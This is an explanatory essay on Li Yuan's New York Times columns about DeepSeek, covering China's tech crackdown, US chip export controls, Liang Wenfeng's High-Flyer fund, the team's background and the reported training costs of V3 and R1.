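# Li Yuan's 2025 New York Times columns on DeepSeek

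## Li Yuan and China's technology industry before DeepSeek

Li Yuan writes The New New World, a New York Times column on Chinese technology, business and politics. Her January 2025 column described how state media and social media in China celebrated the success of DeepSeek, a little-known AI company in Hangzhou, as a lift for a discouraged tech industry and a public tired of a stagnating economy. In February she wrote about Chinese leader Xi Jinping's efforts to win back private business. Two years before these columns, she had explained to Times readers why China had not invented ChatGPT.

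Yuan (her family name) began at Xinhua, China's state news agency, which sent her to Afghanistan, Thailand and Laos. She then spent 14 years at The Wall Street Journal as a telecom reporter in New York, editor of the paper's Chinese-language website in Beijing and, from 2015, writer of a weekly column, China Circuit. The Times hired her in the spring of 2018 as its first Asia technology columnist. *NY Times hires WSJ's Yuan as Asia tech columnist* (Roush, 2018) reprints the announcement, in which the editors mentioned her columns on apps for rural users, unmanned shops and sexual harassment in Chinese tech companies. They also mentioned online censorship and Beijing's push to take direct stakes in the companies, two subjects she returned to when she wrote about AI.

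In May 2022, during Shanghai's long Covid lockdown, she and several other Chinese journalists started a Chinese-language podcast, Bu Mingbai ("I Don't Understand"). Yuan, then living in Seoul, told the editor Jeremy Goldkorn that she had felt depressed and wanted to do something for a Chinese audience, as he records in *After the protests, a glimmer of hope*. Censors blocked the podcast from the second episode on and made its name a sensitive word on the Chinese internet, according to ChinaFile's *Bu Mingbai Podcast* (2023). Nationalist bloggers regularly attack Yuan as an agent of foreign forces.

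She also told Goldkorn that she talks to as many people as she can and spends her waking hours reading Weibo and WeChat, China's main social networks. This is a good way to learn the mood of the people who post there, as far as censorship allows, but a less obvious way to find out why a particular team of engineers succeeded. That difference matters when reading her DeepSeek columns.

### ZTE and the foreign chips

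One of Li's first subjects at The Times was ZTE, a telecom equipment maker in Shenzhen that had nearly collapsed. ZTE had broken American sanctions by selling to Iran and North Korea, and the US government concluded that it had then lied about disciplining the staff responsible. On 16 April 2018, the government barred ZTE from buying American components for seven years. Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018) describes how Zhang Zhenhui, an executive vice president, landed in Dubai that day to find a dozen missed calls. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and it reported a loss for the quarter. The government lifted the ban in July only after ZTE had paid $1.4 billion and replaced much of its management, including Zhang.

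Yuan's June 2018 column, "ZTE's Near-Collapse May Be China's Sputnik Moment", compared China's alarm over its dependence on foreign chips to the alarm that led the United States to spend heavily on science after the Soviet Union launched its satellite in 1957. *How the ZTE Case Will Affect U.S.-China Relations* (2018), published by China-US Focus, similarly described the Chinese public's reaction as "disillusionment". Xi had warned for years about relying on other countries for core technology, but ZTE's near-collapse may have been the first time that ordinary people understood the danger.

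In 2016 Xi called on tech companies to build up domestic chip manufacturing, and 27 industry leaders responded by forming a High-End Semiconductor Alliance. Two years later, Fortune (2018) noted that China still depended on foreign chips. Its internet companies had built some of the best consumer apps in the world, but the apps relied on parts that a foreign government could withhold.

### The tech crackdown

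The next blow was the tech crackdown, the Chinese government's campaign of fines, blocked share listings and new rules against private technology companies from late 2020 to about 2023. It began in November 2020, when financial regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, two days before trading was to start. The sale would have been the largest in history, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech days earlier. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its dominance. That July, within days of the ride-hailing company Didi's listing in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores in China to remove its app.

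Observers disagreed about the motive. In July 2021, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that some people saw ordinary antitrust policy of the kind Western governments were also trying, while others saw a grab for data. He thought it more plausible that the Communist Party was reminding big companies who was in charge (Acemoglu, 2021). Yuan later took much the same view.

The damage is easier to establish than the motive. Project Syndicate's interview *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* puts the companies' loss in market value at more than $1 trillion. Zhang, a legal scholar who wrote a book on how China regulates its tech industry, saw few benefits, if any. New competitors did not appear, the incumbents became more entrenched, and investors lost confidence. For a start-up that needed outside money for slow, uncertain work, the loss of investor confidence mattered most.

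### Why China didn't invent ChatGPT

Chinese companies were just coming out of the crackdown when OpenAI, an American start-up, released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release was a greater blow because China had seemed to be ahead. The government had made AI a national priority in 2017 and spent tens of billions of dollars on it. Chinese researchers were soon publishing at least as many AI papers as Americans, and experts expected the personal data of a huge population to give Chinese developers an edge. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT ended this apparent lead almost overnight.

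OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so people there reached it through virtual private networks and offshore services, as *China Chases Chatbots* reported. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba announced rivals, and the share prices of Chinese AI companies rose sharply. Matsakis (2023) called this rush a frenzy in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*. But when Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, its chief executive showed only pre-recorded answers and admitted on stage that the model was "not perfect".

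Yuan (2023) published her explanation, *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT*, on 17 February 2023. She wrote that in the 1990s most Chinese tech companies were private and had foreign investors, and the government paid them little attention because it did not grasp what the internet would become. By the 2010s the largest of them were worth about as much as their American counterparts, and services such as WeChat and Alipay worked better than anything comparable in the United States. She then asked what had gone wrong since. According to Eric Hernández's Spanish summary of the column, she gave several causes that reinforce one another.

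The heaviest constraint is state control over private companies. Yuan interpreted the crackdown as an effort to ensure that no company or public figure had as much influence over Chinese society as the Party. Officials punished prominent founders and also acquired small stakes and board seats in some tech companies, which gave them a say in how those companies were run. Even Duolingo, a language-learning app, disappeared from Chinese app stores for almost a year while it tightened control of its content. According to this argument, founders who watch this happen learn to keep their ambitions modest.

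Censorship also harmed Chinese developers of language models by narrowing the range of text they could use for training. They were answerable, too, for their models' output to users. Yuan repeated a joke then circulating in the industry, that in China developers have to teach machines both how to speak and how not to speak. Small internet businesses had the same problem with any new product, since they could not know in advance what the censors would permit.

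Investors and company heads also blamed their own industry, telling Li Yuan that they had chased quick profits while Silicon Valley paid for research with no certain return. The government's crackdown made this worse, because few people will fund a ten-year project in an industry that officials may target next year.

Yuan did not think that government money could fill the gap. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, had found officials trying to steer every step of the innovation process, and she judged that this had achieved little. Her example was Wu Dao, a language model from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which admirers called the largest in the world but which had little lasting effect. She cited Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, who holds that innovation comes from people who think freely and follow their own interests,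 and that central control stifles it. She also mentioned more practical obstacles. American labs were keeping some of their algorithms secret, and Chinese companies might run short of computing power if Washington restricted the supply of chips.

Bao Yungang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a rather different explanation at about the same time. According to Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post, Bao wrote on Weibo that creating a ChatGPT takes visionary leaders, first-rate teams and a great deal of funding. He gave much of the credit to OpenAI's switch in 2019 from a non-profit to a company with capped profits. He did not list politics as a factor, but a scientist at a state academy could hardly have done so on a censored network.

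The larger problem is that ChatGPT is a poor test of whether censorship held China back. Companies in Europe and Japan didn't invent it either, though they weren't under Communist Party control. Google had ample talent and money and had developed much of the underlying technology, but a start-up still got there first. China's failure to invent ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of faults particular to China. Yuan's evidence for the crackdown's effect on investment is solid. Her argument that censorship prevented a Chinese ChatGPT is plausible but less well supported, and later events have weakened it, as the title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* indicates, although adoption is different from invention. Xu remains sceptical, but on other grounds. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) emphasises economic governance,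 weak demand, overcapacity and deflation.

Yuan's 2023 column was about how the Chinese state treats companies. It did not claim that Chinese people cannot innovate, though that was a common belief. Fortune (2025) quotes the usual version, that the US innovates and China iterates, and a ruder one, that China imitates. Yuan's argument allows for exceptions. If she was right, a Chinese breakthrough would most likely come from a company that officials had overlooked and whose owner could pay for research without asking nervous investors.

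### The export controls

The chip restrictions that Yuan listed among the obstacles were already tightening when she wrote. Whereas the ban on ZTE had punished one company for breaking the law, the export controls that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2022 applied to all of China. They were intended to keep the most advanced AI from China, especially its military. They restricted the sale of chips that exceeded set limits on computing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. The limit on data exchange matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and these chips must constantly share their results.

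The rule cut China off from Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips that most leading labs used for training. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, quickly designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly, which kept them just within the legal limits. Chinese companies could buy this very good hardware for about a year, until Washington banned its sale in October 2023, and they could keep what they had already bought. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the US extended the restrictions to the fast memory that AI chips depend on. A week before DeepSeek released its best-known model, the outgoing Biden administration announced a plan to ration AI chips across most of the world.

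### January 2025

By this time pessimism in China extended well beyond the tech industry. In March 2024 Yuan told a student interviewer about new words she was collecting from the Chinese internet: "run", for leaving the country, "lie flat", for giving up on ambition, and "the last generation", for young people who did not plan to have children. House prices were falling, and nearly 60% of household wealth was in housing. Youth unemployment had passed 21% the previous summer, after which the government stopped publishing the figure. Yuan expected the economy to keep slumping and thought it was a mistake to see the Chinese government as especially strategic. She told Kurosawa (2024), in *Li Yuan on China's Crisis of Confidence*, that American policy should not rest on "blown-up fear" of China.

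On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, which the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng had founded in 2023, released R1, a reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in written steps before answering. On mathematics and programming tests, it roughly equalled o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it responds, so anyone could run and adapt it. People often call this open source, though the term is loose because DeepSeek did not release its training data. The company had reported a cost of under $6 million for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. This widely repeated figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

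Investors took a week to react. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in market value for any company. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 3%, as Lim (2025) reported in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap to train, nobody would need so many of Nvidia's chips. The fear passed, and by June Nvidia's shares were at a record high.

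In Washington, the argument was about export controls. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the gap between the US and China was narrower than people had assumed and that the US had to rethink the controls. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Yuan had used the same comparison for ZTE, but this time the Americans were the ones alarmed.

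In China, the excitement started before the markets moved. Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek's achievement might change the nation's fortune. He was particularly delighted that it had come from "a pure Chinese company", according to a Bloomberg report that Gulf News ran as *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek's feat, gloat about US chip curbs*.

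## High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng and the DeepSeek team, 2015 to January 2025

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, grew up in Zhanjiang, a city on China's southern coast, where his father taught in a primary school. There were many ways to get rich in Guangdong province in the 1990s, and he remembers parents who came to the house and thought studying was useless. Lazarus (2025) writes in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* that he was a straight-A student and went to Zhejiang University at 17 to study electronics and communication engineering. He finished his master's degree in 2010 with a thesis on tracking algorithms for surveillance cameras, according to *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?*, a New York Times profile that Malaysia's The Star reprinted without a byline.

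Liang avoids publicity. Most of what outsiders know about his thinking comes from two long interviews with Yu Lili of Waves, an outlet of the Chinese tech publisher 36Kr. The first, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, appeared in May 2023, and the second on 17 July 2024. Some articles date the second to November 2024, when ChinaTalk published an English translation, *Deepseek*. Yu plainly admired Liang, and nobody has independently checked Liang's description of his company. But he gave both interviews before DeepSeek was famous, so they are good evidence of what he meant to do.

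After university, Liang rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one field after another. A friend whose Shenzhen company became the drone maker DJI wanted him to join its team building flying machines, which sounded like nonsense at the time. Liang settled on finance, opened an investment firm called Jacobi in 2013, and founded High-Flyer with several university friends in 2015.

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which trades using mathematical models instead of human judgement of each company. Individual investors dominate China's stock market and often trade on impulse, and High-Flyer's models made money from their habits. Almost all of China's other top quantitative funds had founders who had worked at American or European hedge funds. High-Flyer's team was local, and Liang told Yu that nobody in its core group, himself included, had started with any quantitative trading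 experience. One of the fund's two main salespeople had come from the German machinery trade, and the other had written software for a brokerage.

### Growth, losses and regulators

Published figures for High-Flyer's size vary widely. In September 2021 it managed about 90 billion yuan ($14.1 billion), more than any other quantitative fund in China, according to Bloomberg's *China's Top Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Apologizes for Losses*. It passed 100 billion yuan at some point that year. In January 2025 WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* put it at around $8 billion. A few weeks later, Yicai Global (2025) reported that a member of the fund's marketing department put it at a little over 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). By January 2026 it managed more than 70 billion yuan, after an average return of 56.6% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder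 Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026).

These numbers are hard to reconcile. A return of 56.6% turns 20 billion yuan into about 31 billion, so either investors added nearly 40 billion during 2025 or the marketing department's figure was incomplete. Most of this money presumably belonged to clients. Liang could spend only the fund's fees and its partners' own profits on AI, and none of these figures measure those.

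High-Flyer's growth stopped abruptly. In December 2021 it apologised to investors for the largest fall in its history, which it blamed partly on mistimed trades. "We feel deeply guilty," it wrote. In January 2022 it publicly denied a rumour that quantitative funds had driven down Chinese shares by selling together, according to Jiang, Cao and colleagues in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*. Liang's business was by then under growing regulatory pressure. He reportedly gave 138 million yuan to charity in 2022 under the name "an ordinary little pig".

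Things got worse in February 2024, when shares in small Chinese companies collapsed. High-Flyer was among the funds that wrote to clients to explain their poor results and promise better risk management, according to New Straits Times' *Hedge Funds Struggle to Calm Investors* (2024). Regulators, who were trying to revive the stock market, were also watching big traders more closely.

Peter Alexander, a consultant who studies Chinese hedge funds, told The New York Times that High-Flyer had to shut its main investment product that month. He said DeepSeek grew out of a side project that gave the fund's PhDs something to do, and that it "really went into overdrive" only after the closure. The dates support only part of this. Liang had most of his chips by 2021 and founded DeepSeek in 2023, so the closure caused neither, although it may have freed people and money for what followed. Earlier regulatory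 pressure is a more likely cause, and Lazarus gives it as a reason for the fund's turn to AI. Liang did not mention it when Yu asked why a quantitative fund was building language models, but a Chinese fund manager has good reasons not to complain about regulators in print.

### Ten thousand chips

High-Flyer began with a single graphics chip. It had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019, when it set up an AI company and built a supercomputer, Firefly I, for about 200 million yuan. Firefly II, which followed in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, Ma (2025) also dates High-Flyer's purchases of thousands of chips to 2021. According to the magazine Caijing, no more than five companies in China owned over 10,000 such chips in 2023, and most of the others were technology giants.

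Liang told Yu that trading alone needed only a few chips, but that he was curious about how far AI could go. He said GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had made it clear that progress would take a great deal of computing power. He compared the purchase to a household buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. A business partner described him to the Financial Times as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who could not explain his plan beyond saying that it would change the game.

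Liang bought the A100s legally, about a year before the export controls of October 2022 stopped their sale to China. The number of chips he added later is disputed. The analyst Dylan Patel's best guess was more than 50,000 from Hopper, the Nvidia generation after the A100, which includes the H800. Chinese researchers and investors who met privately on 26 January 2025 rejected that figure and counted 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's own papers mention 2,048 H800s for training V3, which fits either estimate because a paper on one model need not list chips the company used for other work.

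### A laboratory without investors

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would build large AI models. In a statement that Baptista reported for Reuters, it promised to set up an independent research group and "explore the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability). It named the group DeepSeek in May and founded it as a company in July. Liang said DeepSeek would do research rather than build models for finance or other particular industries. It would start with language models because he suspected that human thought might be largely a process of language.

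DeepSeek took no outside money in these years, though not entirely by choice. In May 2023 Liang said he was talking to possible funders and had found venture capitalists wary. They wanted products soon and needed to sell their stakes eventually, while he was offering basic research with a poor expected return. But High-Flyer had a research budget and gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity, some of which he could redirect. By July 2024 he had stopped looking for outside funding. He told Yu that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and that "money has never been the problem for us."

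His hiring followed High-Flyer's example. Most people in core technical posts were new graduates or had graduated a year or two earlier, and by 2024 he also mentioned PhD students in their fourth or fifth year. He argued that experienced people will say at once how to do a thing, while inexperienced people have to work out what suits the present situation. He conceded that anyone in a hurry should hire experienced people, but said that ability and enthusiasm mattered more over a longer period and that China had plenty of people with both. He probably also hired this way partly out of necessity. Investors had told Yu that many suitable people could be found only in laboratories such as OpenAI's, and a small, unknown company in Hangzhou would have struggled to attract them.

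These recruits had unusual freedom. High-Flyer set no performance targets, and at DeepSeek nobody assigned roles in advance. Researchers who noticed a problem found colleagues interested in it, and anyone could use the computing cluster without asking permission. Management put more people and chips behind an idea once it looked promising. WIRED notes that teams at the big Chinese internet companies, by contrast, often compete for computing power. DeepSeek could offer this freedom because it had chips to spare, and a laboratory with 500 chips could hardly have done the same.

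Liang's best example is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the earlier text to choose each new token. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is now, and a value, which holds the information to use. In a long text, these lists fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses keys and values together into one much shorter list, which needs only 5% to 13% of the usual memory.

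The idea came from a young researcher who had been summarising how attention methods had developed and thought of designing an alternative. Liang formed a team to develop it, and they took months to make it work. DeepSeek then charged 1 yuan per million tokens for V2, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and others cut their prices within weeks. Liang said he had not expected this and that his price left a small profit.

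### Why DeepSeek published its work

DeepSeek released its models' weights and described its methods in detailed papers. In 2023 Liang explained that he wanted even small app developers to have cheap access to language models and did not want a few companies to monopolise them. A year later he argued that secrecy protects a new technology only briefly, and that even OpenAI's had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate, which competitors could not copy. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that it helped with recruitment because researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work.

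DeepSeek did lose something by sharing its methods, since competitors could use them at once. But the argument that it lost nothing makes more sense for DeepSeek than for most companies, because it had no investors who expected a return on secret technology, and selling access to its models was a sideline.

He also had a national reason. He told Yu that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and that the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality. He wanted China to contribute original work. He thought Chinese companies had enough capital for this but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. In 2024 he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the world's best because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that their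 less efficient use of data doubled this to four times as much.

### How homegrown was the team?

Liang told Yu that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas and that "they are all local". The claim became part of DeepSeek's legend, and Zegart and Johnston tested a similar one in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people credited on the company's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They found profiles for 211 and institutional affiliations for 201, then sorted these people by the countries where they had held affiliations over their careers.

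Of the 201, 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation, and 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine, about a quarter, had been affiliated with an American institution at some time, 31 of them for just one year. The share with foreign experience was similar among the 31 people who worked on all five papers. Half of the 28 of them with affiliations listed in OpenAlex had spent time abroad.

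Taken at face value, this contradicts Liang, but the data look unreliable. He might not consider someone a returnee after a one-year visit during a PhD, but nine people had American affiliations lasting five years or more. However, the study also includes Liang himself among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, and nothing in his known biography supports that. It lists four authors who apparently never studied or worked in China, although they wrote papers for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. The American institutions in these careers include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and the Electric Power Research Institute, where people are unlikely to learn to build language models.

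Most likely, the catalogue has merged different people with the same name, which is easy to do with Chinese names in Latin letters. Such errors mostly add foreign experience that a person never had. But the catalogue also misses some foreign experience, because it lists only publications and some people took degrees abroad without publishing there. It also leaves out 22 authors, and the ten who had profiles but no affiliations seem to be mostly beginners. On balance 55% is probably too low, but only the researchers' CVs could confirm this. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update used much the same method, with much the same weakness, and found a similar share, 53.5% of 271 people.

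The count also gives every author equal weight. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. A study would need to weight them differently to show who invented what.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that the team was inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. OpenAI's o1 system card had author medians of 338 and 6. The two groups are about level, though merged profiles would inflate DeepSeek's numbers. The figures are also compatible with what Liang said, since a PhD student at a top university may have published a good deal without ever having had a job. The evidence fits a largely homegrown team of young researchers with good academic records, but the claim that the team was entirely homegrown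 rests on Liang's word.

### What the models cost

The figure that frightened investors in January 2025 comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips spent on the final version of V3 by $2, the assumed price of renting one chip for an hour. It did the same for R1 in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which Nature published in September 2025.

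| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

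DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, so the whole run lasted about 55 days.

The reported chip-hours are also believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of what an H800 can do at its standard 16-bit precision. Well-run laboratories commonly reach this rate, and DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format.

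So $5.576 million is a reasonable price for the final run, and DeepSeek said the figure covered only that. The chips cost far more. Firefly II alone cost 1 billion yuan, about $157 million at the exchange rate of the time, or 28 times as much as the run. Zegart and Johnston mention expert estimates of nearly half a billion dollars for DeepSeek's true computing costs. That total must include far more than one training run, so it does not show that DeepSeek lied about V3.

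The R1 figure is even easier to misread. The $294,000 paid only for teaching an existing model to reason, and it comes on top of the cost of V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* suggest that it covered the entire model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* had already warned that people were confusing the two stages. The two costs add up to $5.87 million, which still omits the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using its old A100s.

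DeepSeek acknowledged in the Nature supplement that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It said this was unintentional.

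## The January 2025 column and its explanation of DeepSeek

Yuan's column *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment* appeared just after Nvidia's shares fell at the end of January 2025. Some people in China were calling the news Silicon Valley's "darkest hour" and a tipping point in the technological rivalry with the United States. On the evening of Monday 27 January, four of the ten most popular topics on Weibo were about DeepSeek.

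Yuan wrote that people in China took the news as "a shot in the arm" at a gloomy time for business and the public. Social media users and state news outlets treated it as proof that China could innovate even while Washington withheld the most advanced chips.

Other evidence from those weeks supports her description of the mood. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, quoted Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the software company Qihoo 360, who expected DeepSeek to play a key part in a Chinese team of "Avengers" against American dominance in AI. Ordinary users admired the poems DeepSeek wrote in Chinese. A column in Caixin Global (2025) reported that during the Spring Festival holiday, people searched for DeepSeek on Baidu far more often than for holiday films or the travel rush. Search data is probably better evidence than Weibo's list of popular topics, which the company edits under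 official supervision.

But people may search out of curiosity rather than confidence, and foreign reporters had few ways to find out more. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, told Columbia Journalism Review that journalists' visas are very hard to get, so most reporters work remotely, by phone and by following people online. One of her sources said that young Chinese people had been inspired by technology such as OpenAI's and were not trying to unseat America. Such people may have been delighted by DeepSeek without posting about national destiny.

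In May 2025 Yuan returned to the contrast between technology and the economy in her column "There Are Two Chinas, and America Must Understand Both", which the blog post *Rethinking Trade* (2025) excerpts. She wrote that the technological success that had impressed Americans was only one side of the Chinese economy. On the other side, which she called "gloomy China", consumers were spending little, unemployment was rising, the housing crisis continued and companies were preparing for the trade war.

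### Did the sanctions backfire?

Yuan quoted Hu Xijin, the retired editor in chief of Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid. Hu argued that China has substantial technological resources and that American sanctions in one area spur such a country to broader and more resilient progress. He concluded that the United States cannot suppress China and that its chip policy "may ultimately backfire". This view was popular. Sun Chenghao, a foreign relations expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also told The New York Times that sanctions had left China no choice but to develop.

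This explanation is partly right. DeepSeek had good reason to save computing power and found clever ways to do it. But it used American chips that it had bought before the export controls or that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. The controls helped DeepSeek only if it would have done worse with more chips, and Liang clearly did not think so, since he called the ban his main problem.

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson from Hu in a passage that accompanies Tan's *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, an essay on ChinaTalk. He argued that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, since a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but a hundred billion cannot. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, many of them weaker models, and Amodei thought that without the controls it would have had only the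 best. Others dispute that count, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but he was right that the number of chips matters. R1 showed what a very good team could do with a modest supply in early 2025, but we can infer little from that about a contest that takes millions of chips.

### Yuan's 2023 argument and DeepSeek

Yuan's 2023 column on why China had not invented ChatGPT suggests a different explanation of DeepSeek, in which Chinese policy was the main obstacle. If political pressure makes founders cautious and investors impatient, a Chinese company could do research like OpenAI's only if officials left it alone and its owner could pay for it. This inference from the 2023 column is separate from the January column's report of the celebrations.

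DeepSeek fits the description well. Liang's fund paid for it, and few people had noticed it. According to INSEAD Knowledge, it was not on Hurun's 2024 list of China's top 50 AI companies. It also was not one of the "six little tigers", the start-ups that the industry considered most promising. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California San Diego, called it an outlier without strong ties to the government and concluded that some of China's best innovation can come "where the government least expects it."

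Sun and Zhang (2025), two scholars at the University of Technology Sydney, went further in *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies*. They wrote on 29 January that DeepSeek was sending the Chinese government a message "that excessive control kills innovation." They noted that officials had loosened their grip on tech companies after ChatGPT appeared. Liang founded DeepSeek in mid-2023, which is consistent with that account.

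Censorship fits this explanation less well. In 2023 China issued rules requiring chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek complied. When asked what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, its chatbot said the question was beyond its scope. Censorship made the product worse for anyone interested in Chinese history or politics, but it did not stop DeepSeek from building a leading model, contrary to what Yuan's 2023 argument suggested.

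The regulators' treatment of High-Flyer also complicates the simple rule that control kills innovation. Several writers believed that pressure on speculative trading helped push Liang towards AI. If so, state control of one industry drove money and talent into another, though hardly by design. The dates only partly support this account.

DeepSeek is also not a hard test of Yuan's argument. She expects most Chinese companies to fall short but allows for exceptions, so her argument would be compatible with the evidence whether or not R1 existed. Whether such exceptions stayed rare would be a better test.

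### A company unlike its rivals

Tan, a doctoral student at MIT and former software engineer, tried to explain how DeepSeek had beaten Chinese companies with far more money and staff. Employees at many of those companies work "996", from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. The companies often ask for weekly or even daily reports and rank employees against one another. At Pinduoduo, an online retailer, staff reportedly work up to 380 hours a month, more than twelve hours a day with no days off, and managers scrutinise how long they spend in the bathroom. Tan thought these practices had worked while companies were racing to add features and win users, but had stifled the creativity they needed once the number of new internet users levelled off in the late 2010s.

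DeepSeek had about 150 employees and did without the reports and internal contests, but it was still hard to get a job there. A headhunter who had worked with the company told a Chinese outlet that it wanted people with at most three to five years of experience and would reject anyone with more than eight. It was known to reject applicants who had won anything less than gold in programming or mathematics competitions, and it paid more than ByteDance. By contrast, Zhipu, a start-up funded by Tencent, Alibaba and a Beijing state fund, hired prominent industry veterans.

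Unlike the government or the universities, DeepSeek's management might explain why the company did better than Alibaba and Baidu, which operate under the same government and can recruit from the same universities. But DeepSeek also had thousands of good chips and an owner who didn't need a profit, and Tan's comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of flat management. Much of the evidence about the company's culture also comes from Liang himself.

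Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, added another reason for caution in a comment within the essay. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC had done very well by hiring experienced engineers from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. In his view, AI was at an unusual moment when young people who thought differently were often more useful than experts trained on older methods. If so, DeepSeek's way of hiring may suit language models in the 2020s but offer little guidance to Chinese industry in general.

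### The case for state support

Ruby Scanlon (2025), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the government much more credit in *Beyond DeepSeek*. She argued that DeepSeek was "not an isolated event" but the product of a state-backed strategy. She reported that by 2022 China had more than 2,100 government guidance funds, which combine public and private investment, with a total target size of $1.86 trillion, though many fell short of their goals. Beijing had also spent over $6 billion on computing centres in the west of the country, and at least 17 provinces had promised AI companies vouchers for computing.

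Her evidence that this money reached DeepSeek is weak. In December 2023 the company became a "national high-tech enterprise", a status that brings lower taxes and access to subsidies and grants. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have the same status, and lower taxes are worth little to a laboratory with small profits. Scanlon did not claim that DeepSeek received a voucher. The vouchers were worth up to about $300,000 per company, which would have paid for about 150,000 chip-hours at $2 each, or roughly a twentieth of V3's final training run.

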